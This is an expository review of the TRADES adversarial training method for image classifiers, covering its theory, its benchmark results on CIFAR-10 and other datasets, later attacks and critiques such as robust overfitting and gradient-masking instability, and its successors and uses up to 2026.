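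The theorem puts λ inside the loss, as φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ), while the algorithm puts it outside, as φ(f(X)f(X′))/λ. Suppose λ = 1/6 and the product f(X)f(X′) is 0.5, so that the two scores agree in sign. With the hinge loss, the theorem's term is max(1 − 3, 0) = 0, but the algorithm's is 6 × max(1 − 0.5, 0) = 3. Moving λ outside the loss means that it determines how much a missing margin counts instead of how large a margin is enough. When β = 1/λ is below 1, the algorithm's form also stops being an upper bound, since an altered picture that has just crossed the boundary adds only about β to the loss and must add at least 1 for the bound to hold.

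The theorem also uses the true maximum over the budget, but ten gradient steps may not find the worst altered picture. Zhang and colleagues expected a more exhaustive search to give a better defense. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) instead adapts TRADES to stop the search early, soon after the network misclassifies the altered picture.

The paper uses cross-entropy in both terms, but the released code uses KL divergence in the robustness term. Later descriptions of the method also use KL divergence there, including *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), as does the attack library Torchattacks, which offers the inner search as a separate attack. The order of the two predictions also varies. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the prediction for the altered input first, which would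 change the robustness term in the worked example from 0.335 to 0.382. Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

Replacing cross-entropy with KL divergence changes how the network's weights are updated. The cross-entropy between two predictions is their KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. In the worked example, this is 0.835 = 0.335 + 0.500. The entropy is constant during the search for an altered picture, so the target of the search is the same with either loss. But when the weights are updated, minimizing cross-entropy also pushes the network toward more certain predictions.

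The bound also needs a loss that can't fall below a fixed minimum when the network's answer changes. Cross-entropy has this property, but KL divergence doesn't. Suppose the network predicts (0.51, 0.49) for the clean input and (0.49, 0.51) for the altered one. The answer has changed, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. The cross-entropy is just over 1 in base-2 logarithms, and with two classes it is never below 1 when the answer changes. A small robustness term based on KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that few answers can be changed.

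### Is the loss still calibrated?

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the divergence term "leads to non-calibration of the TRADES objective", meaning that minimizing the loss may not minimize the error. They make this point in one sentence of their review of related work. Robey (2024) repeats it in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a dissertation posted online in September 2025.

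The objection seems right as a point about guarantees. It is also awkward for Zhang and colleagues, who tell users on their code page that the loss in the robustness term should be classification-calibrated. The use of KL divergence can be partly defended. If the clean prediction were fixed, KL divergence and cross-entropy would differ by a constant, so they would have the same minimizer, and the choice between them would not affect calibration. But the clean prediction comes from the network being trained, so it changes during training and may be wrong or nearly tied.

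Robey and colleagues' main argument, which also applies to PGD adversarial training, is that an attacker who maximizes a surrogate loss may miss a picture that the network misclassifies. Suppose there are ten classes. One altered picture gets a probability of 0.11 for the true class, 0.09 for one other class and 0.10 for each of the rest, so the network is still right. Another gets 0.49 for the true class, 0.502 for a wrong one and 0.001 for each of the rest, so the network is wrong. The cross-entropy is about 2.21 for the first picture and 0.71 for the second, so the attacker chooses the first and misses the error. The TRADES search can fail in the same way. If the clean prediction is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others, the KL divergence is about 1.72 for the first picture and 0.71 for the second.

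Their alternative, BETA, searches for the altered picture that raises a wrong class's score furthest above the true class's, then trains on that picture with the true label. There is little evidence that this fixes a serious problem. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and kept the version of each that did best on a validation set. Under APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, robust accuracy was 44.3% for BETA with ten search steps, 43.3% for TRADES and 44.4% for PGD adversarial training. BETA's lead over TRADES was larger at the end of training, when their accuracies were 44.1% and 41.3%.

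### Earlier methods with similar penalties

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) penalized the difference between clean and altered outputs before TRADES did, using the squared ℓ2 distance between the two sets of logits. It added this penalty to a label loss on both clean and altered pictures. It chose the altered picture by attacking the label, whereas TRADES searches for the picture that maximizes its own penalty.

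Comparing logits differs from comparing probabilities. Logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) produce the same probabilities, so the KL divergence is zero, but the squared ℓ2 distance between the logits is 18.

Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted white-box attacks of up to ten steps, against 3.9% for adversarial training without the penalty. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model with up to 1,000 PGD steps, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%. (Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figure came from other, unreleased models.) The pairing had made the loss surface bumpier, which slowed the attacks but didn't stop them. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, concluded that the method may give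 some real robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticized the method for training on the label loss of clean pictures, which departs from the objective of Madry and colleagues. TRADES departs further because it has no label loss on altered pictures. Departing from that objective evidently doesn't make a defense fail on its own.

Virtual adversarial training is much more similar to TRADES. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* introduced it in 2015, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues developed it further in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). Like TRADES, it adds to the ordinary loss the largest KL divergence between the predictions on the clean input and on a nearby altered input. The gradient of this divergence is zero at the clean input, and both methods get around this with a tiny random displacement.

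The methods differ mostly in how they use the penalty. Miyato and colleagues measure the perturbation limit in ℓ2 distance, usually take only one search step, and hold the clean prediction fixed when they update the weights. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, particularly when few training examples have labels. On CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 labels, their method reduced the network's natural error from 6.67% to 5.81%. So nearly the same penalty can improve natural accuracy when used for light smoothing, although TRADES usually lowers that accuracy.

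Zhang and colleagues cite this work and say that its loss lacks theoretical guarantees. However, their list of differences in formulation covers three other regularization methods but not this one, and their CIFAR-10 comparisons also omit it. Because the penalties are so similar, the novelty of TRADES lies more in its theory and its use of a strong multi-step search to defend against attack than in the form of its loss.

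### The 2019 results on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues first varied β. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031. They also trained a small network on MNIST and attacked it with 40-step PGD at ε = 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-10 natural accuracy | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | MNIST natural accuracy | MNIST robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
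| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On CIFAR-10, each added point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of natural accuracy as β rose. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18.2 points and reduced natural accuracy by 4.3. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6.0 points and reduced natural accuracy by 5.3. On MNIST, natural accuracy hardly changed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

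For the main comparison they used WRN-34-10, the wide residual network architecture that Madry and colleagues had used. With TRADES at β = 6, the network had a natural accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 56.61% under 20-step PGD. The figures for PGD adversarial training were 87.30% and 47.04%. The next table splits the robust error into natural and boundary error, in percentage points. It includes stability training, a 2016 method by Zheng and colleagues that also penalizes differences in output but uses random noise instead of an attack.

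| Method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 12.7 | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 11.4 | 39.5 | 50.9 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 15.1 | 28.3 | 43.4 |
| Stability training | 5.4 | 94.5 | 99.9 |

At β = 6, TRADES had an error rate on unaltered pictures 2.4 percentage points higher than PGD adversarial training, but its boundary error was 12 points lower. The PGD attack could change the answer on a third of the pictures that the TRADES network got right, compared with 46% for the network trained with PGD adversarial training. At β = 1, TRADES had slightly lower natural and boundary error, so its advantage didn't come only from giving up accuracy for robustness.

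Stability training, which penalizes random changes instead of searching for the worst one, left the network with almost no robustness, because an attacker looks for the worst change and random noise rarely comes close to it.

More attack steps had broken adversarial logit pairing, but when Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 steps against TRADES, robust accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. This rules out slow convergence of that attack but not weaknesses that a different attack could find, and later attacks did lower the figure. The small margins at β = 1 also call for some caution, because differences of one or two points between single networks may come from the training run and not the method. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own network with PGD adversarial training for another experiment, its natural accuracy was 85.49%, nearly two points below the 87.30% in the main comparison.

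## How well has TRADES held up?

Zhang and colleagues invited anyone to attack two of their trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for MNIST. They published the weights, so attackers had full white-box access. Their code page ranks the attacks by the share of the 10,000 test images that the network still gets right.

### The open invitation

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (ε = 0.031) | MNIST (ε = 0.3) |
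|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps (CIFAR-10) or 40 steps (MNIST) | 56.61% | 96.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | 95.60% |
| FAB, June 2019 | 53.44% | 93.33% |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | not listed |
| Square Attack, March 2020 | not listed | 92.58% |
| Strongest listed attack | 52.92% (December 2020) | 92.46% (August 2021) |

The robust accuracy first reported for TRADES was too high. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack fooled the network on 369 more images than 20-step PGD did. On MNIST, it nearly doubled the robust error, from 3.93% to 7.54%.

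Most of the drop came early, from FAB, which searches for the nearest misclassified picture rather than the highest loss. FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. Two others are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and the fourth is Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. An attack from October 2019 had already brought the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy down to 53.07%, and later attacks fooled it on only 15 more pictures. Several quite different attacks came within 0.2 points of one another, which suggests that the true figure is not far below 52.92%, although no set of attacks can prove that.

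On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy three points more than 1,000 steps of PGD did. A black-box attack shouldn't normally beat a white-box one, so PGD was probably following somewhat unreliable gradients.

Still, TRADES lost less than four points on either dataset, while many defenses of its time lost nearly all their robustness. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) lists several that relied on misleading gradients and failed against better attacks. Adversarial logit pairing had also failed.

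### Early stopping

The same paper by Rice and colleagues challenges the claim that TRADES improved on PGD adversarial training. Partway through adversarial training, a network's robust error on new pictures starts to rise, even as its loss on the training pictures keeps falling. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*. Ordinary networks rarely get worse on new pictures when they are trained for longer.

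They repeated PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The robust error on test pictures reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. They saw the same pattern on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. TRADES also overfits. When they ran its public code to the end, robust error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from partway through training) to 50.6%.

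The stopping point therefore matters a great deal when comparing methods. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES and 53.0% for PGD adversarial training. Rice and colleagues say that the TRADES figure depended on an early checkpoint. When they also stopped PGD adversarial training at its best checkpoint, its robust error was 42.3% under the same 20-step attack. A lead of nearly ten points for TRADES had become a deficit of one. (They give the depth of the shared architecture as 28 layers, where the TRADES code says 34. A shallower network would hardly have helped their side of the comparison.)

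They chose that checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which normally makes a result look better than it is. To see how much this mattered, they trained a ResNet-18 with 1,000 training pictures held out and used those pictures to decide when to stop training. The checkpoint chosen this way had a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the one that did best on the test set. The bias seems small, at least for that network, and they say the published TRADES result benefited from the same kind of choice.

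Their result doesn't rule out an advantage for TRADES, because they compared the methods under PGD. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt trained models with both methods, using the same architecture, training budget and three random seeds, then tested them with AutoAttack. With basic data augmentation on CIFAR-10, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 52.9% and PGD adversarial training 51.6%. With cutout, which masks part of each training picture, the figures were 53.3% and 52.1%. In Robey and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-18, PGD adversarial training was ahead by about as much. I think the TRADES loss itself adds around one percentage point of robust accuracy, though I have some doubt about even that.

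### Gradient masking in some training runs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that the method can go wrong by chance. They trained ResNet-18 networks several times with identical settings, changing only the random seed. Two of their runs on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, came out like this at β = 3:

| | Natural accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
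|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable run is about half as robust as the normal one, but anyone who tested only with PGD would prefer it because it looks both more accurate and more robust. Square Attack lowered its accuracy far more than PGD did, which suggests gradient masking.

Li and colleagues then counted how often this happens. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. With a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, they found the following numbers of unstable runs:

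| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A lower learning rate also made training more stable. At β = 3 with batches of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a rate of 0.1 and none at 0.01. Instability was less common on datasets with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1, all three at β = 3 and none at β = 6.

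These counts come from runs with a constant learning rate, but people usually lower the rate during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it on CIFAR-100, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at β = 3 was unstable, nor was any run at β = 6.

This makes one of the original results less certain. Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES at β = 1 slightly beat PGD adversarial training on both natural and robust accuracy. They measured robust accuracy with PGD, and the CIFAR-10 network they released for others to attack was trained at β = 6. One unstable run in six is no reason to assume that their β = 1 run was unstable, but an AutoAttack figure for it would be useful.

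Li and colleagues trace the problem to the robustness term, which compares two of the network's outputs with each other rather than with a label. A network can reduce this term by making its predictions stable, or by developing a loss surface so rugged that ten gradient steps no longer find the harmful pictures. In an unstable run they followed closely, the gradient of the robustness term spiked when the trouble began, while that of the accuracy term stayed fairly steady. For a few epochs (passes through the training data), the network classified altered training pictures better than clean ones. These observations fit their explanation but don't prove it. Counting unstable runs of PGD adversarial training under the same settings would be a more direct test.

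To detect the problem during training, they use a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much an attack could still gain from the point where it stopped:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\langle x' - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

Here xᵏ is the altered picture after k steps, and the brackets denote the sum of each remaining change times the gradient for that pixel value. Suppose there is only one pixel value, the budget is 0.03, and the gradient is 2. If the attack has raised the value by 0.03, it can't raise it any further, so the FOSC is 0. If it has lowered the value by 0.01, it could still raise it by 0.04, so the FOSC is 0.04 × 2 = 0.08. A high average FOSC means that attacks are not converging.

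Some unstable runs recovered on their own after a brief drop in accuracy on the clean training pictures. The remedy imitates this recovery. If the FOSC exceeds a threshold, the algorithm adds random noise to the pictures in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which forces large weight updates and can move the network out of the rugged region. It also does not save any checkpoint with a high FOSC. On seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.9% to 20.0%, almost the same as for normal runs.

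Li and colleagues conclude that unmodified TRADES "should not be fully trusted as a baseline" when there are more than two classes. I think that is too strong for β = 6, where one run in thirty was unstable and AutoAttack exposes the failure when it happens. The warning matters more to people who lower β to preserve natural accuracy or who choose checkpoints by PGD alone.

TRADES can apparently be unstable in other settings too. When Sournac and colleagues trained it with AugMix, a stronger form of data augmentation, its AutoAttack accuracy averaged 47.7% with a standard deviation of 7.8 points over three seeds. Two runs near 52% and one near 39% would produce those numbers. PGD adversarial training varied by only 0.2 points. This looks like the same kind of instability, but confirming whether gradient masking caused it would require each run's PGD accuracy.

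### Successors and rivals

Several later methods build on TRADES or compete with it. MART (2020) puts extra emphasis on training pictures that the network misclassifies. Adversarial weight perturbation (2020), which works with either TRADES or PGD adversarial training, shifts the network's weights as well as its inputs in a harmful direction during training, so that the network learns to tolerate small changes to both.

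Zhang and colleagues also report results for TRADES combined with random smoothing, which can prove robustness where attack tests can't. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no change to the picture within a certain radius can alter the result. At a radius of 2/255, the combination had a certified robust accuracy of 62.6% and a natural accuracy of 78.7%. The best earlier method in their comparison had a lower certified accuracy, 60.8%, but a higher natural accuracy, 82.1%. The radius is about a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the 62.6% isn't comparable with the AutoAttack figures.

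ADV-COMP-SUM is a direct rival to the TRADES loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, derived it from a multi-class theory, where the TRADES theorem covers only two classes. Its loss is

$$\ell_\tau\big(h(x)/\rho,\,y\big) + \nu \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \big\|\Delta_h(x',y) - \Delta_h(x,y)\big\|_2$$

The first term is a loss on the clean picture, and τ = 1 makes it the usual cross-entropy. Δ lists the true class's score minus each other class's score, and ρ and ν are settings. The loss resembles that of TRADES, but its penalty measures changes in these score differences instead of KL divergence. Like KL divergence, and unlike the penalty in adversarial logit pairing, it ignores a change that raises every class's score by the same amount.

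The theory bounds the robust error in terms of this loss, but the proof requires ν to be at least √(n − 1)/ρ, where n is the number of classes. With ten classes and ρ = 1, ν must be at least 3. The team set both ρ and ν to 1 in its experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover the trained networks. The TRADES algorithm also departs from the theorem behind it.

The results are good nonetheless. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) compares ADV-COMP-SUM with TRADES figures from earlier experiments by Gowal and colleagues, using the same architectures and training procedure. Robustness is measured under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and averaged over three runs. WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and a widening factor of 10.

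| Dataset and network | TRADES: natural / robust | ADV-COMP-SUM: natural / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33% / 55.19% | 84.50% / 55.79% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21% / 56.70% | 85.59% / 57.41% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34% / 57.05% | 86.16% / 57.77% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56% / 29.93% | 63.10% / 31.05% |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03% / 57.84% | 93.98% / 58.13% |

ADV-COMP-SUM was ahead on both measures every time. Its lead in robust accuracy was 0.6 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 0.3 on SVHN.

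### The loss compared with data and scale

The choice of loss accounts for only a small part of the progress on CIFAR-10. The table compares its effect with those of other changes. All figures are robust accuracy under AutoAttack, except the last row, which uses PGD.

| Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training replaced by TRADES | 51.6% | 52.9% | Sournac and colleagues |
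| Weight perturbation added to TRADES | 52.9% | 55.9% | Sournac and colleagues |
| WRN-28-10 replaced by WRN-70-16, both with TRADES | 55.2% | 57.1% | Zhong |
| TRADES replaced by ADV-COMP-SUM in WRN-70-16 | 57.1% | 57.8% | Zhong |
| 500,000 extra pictures added to PGD adversarial training | 53.3% | 59.8% | Rice and colleagues |

The experiments used different networks and training procedures, so the gains can't simply be added together. The training procedure also affects the score. The TRADES network that Zhang and colleagues released in 2019 scores 53.1% under AutoAttack, but the WRN-28-10 in Zhong's comparison scores 55.2% with the same type of loss and fewer layers. Gowal and colleagues trained the WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs, averaged its weights during training and used a different activation function.

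Extra data gave the largest gain. Rice and colleagues used images without human labels and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. Their 59.8% is somewhat inflated, because robust error fluctuated late in training and they picked the best checkpoint on the test set. The average over the last five epochs was 52.9%. TRADES is well suited to unlabeled data because its robustness term doesn't use labels.

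### Use in 2026

Researchers still use TRADES as a standard of comparison. Teymourian and colleagues developed SORA to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by replacing the multi-step search with a single step. They treat TRADES and ten-step PGD adversarial training as "upper-bound baselines", meaning that a fast method would do well to match them. Single-step training can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. They also tested whether the KL divergence used in TRADES could give early warning of this loss, but it reacted later than their own measure, which compares the directions of two gradients.

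Sournac and colleagues used TRADES as a baseline when testing how well a robust model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. They let each model abstain when its uncertainty passed a cutoff, then scored how many wrong answers remained across different cutoffs, with lower scores being better. With basic augmentation, TRADES averaged 8.3 over clean and attacked images, and PGD adversarial training averaged 7.6. TRADES was slightly more robust, but its uncertainty predicted its mistakes less well.

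Their own method, evidential adversarial training, scored 6.5. Its network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which is used to calculate both a prediction and its uncertainty. The training loss has the same structure as that of TRADES, but its penalty compares evidence instead of probabilities for the clean and altered pictures. When the team removed the penalty in a test with AugMix, the average of natural and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 71.5% to 20.1%.

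The new method also uses weight perturbation, so the fairest comparison is with TRADES plus weight perturbation. With basic augmentation, the new method had higher natural accuracy (88.2% against 84.9%) but slightly lower robust accuracy (55.4% against 55.9%). The improvement over TRADES is therefore mostly in natural accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

Other researchers use TRADES to study what networks learn. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) examined how much medical image classifiers depend on patterns that predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. They first trained networks on altered images in which only these fragile patterns matched the labels. One such network still reached 59.2% accuracy on unaltered tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, so the fragile patterns evidently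 carry real information.

They then used TRADES, with β = 5 and ε = 4/255, to train networks to rely less on these patterns. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, for two of their five datasets. The corrupted pictures have blur, noise, compression and similar defects.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary test pictures | Corrupted test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue) | Ordinary | 88.6% | 24.9% |
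| PathMNIST (tissue) | TRADES | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | Ordinary | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST (retina) | TRADES | 72.6% | 60.9% |

TRADES lowered accuracy on ordinary test images in all five datasets but raised it on corrupted images in four. A hospital whose scanners vary a lot might accept that tradeoff even if it expects no attackers. The corruptions were artificial, though, and Mouton and colleagues point out that training an ordinary network on similar corruptions might narrow the gap. They haven't yet tested either network on images from an independent source, such as another hospital.
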